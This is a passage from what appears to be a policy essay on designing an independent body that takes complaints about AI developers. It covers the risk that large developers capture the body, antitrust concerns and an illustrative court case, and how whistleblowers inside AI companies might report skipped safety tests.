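Large developers might dominate the body. They would supply many of its experts, and could afford to file and answer complaints that would exhaust a start-up's resources. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks and other critics already make a similar charge against AI safety rules. Charging fees according to revenue, as NAD does, would help smaller complainants. The body should also have a second examiner reopen a random sample of closed cases, because a body captured by large developers would probably favour them mostly by closing complaints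 early. The EU's 12-month check on an expert's contracts looks rather short for an industry where people often move between competitors.

Companies have captured private safety bodies before. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. A plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel companies, and the Supreme Court held that the Noerr doctrine did not protect the defendant.

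Developers that set up a body together could also break antitrust law if they used it to exchange release dates, or agreed to stop dealing with any company it found at fault. Keeping A's records away from B reduces the first risk, and leaving penalties to a regulator reduces the second. A body inside a regulator would avoid much of the problem, though it might be more open to political pressure. Its head would need protection from dismissal over an unwelcome finding.

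### Insiders who trust no official channel

Some engineers will not trust a regulator, especially one whose political leaders are close to their employer. Beri and Baker suggest offering potential whistleblowers advice on whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. An engineer might talk to an independent adviser before she is ready to talk to an official. The body could also use the anonymous inbox to tell her what it has done with her report, which might reassure her more than a general promise to take reports seriously.

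She may still go to a journalist, or to B. The body should investigate her claim anyway, because refusing would reward A for frightening its staff away from the official route. It doesn't need to accept any document that B shouldn't have. If B says only which test A skipped and when, the body can ask A for the record.
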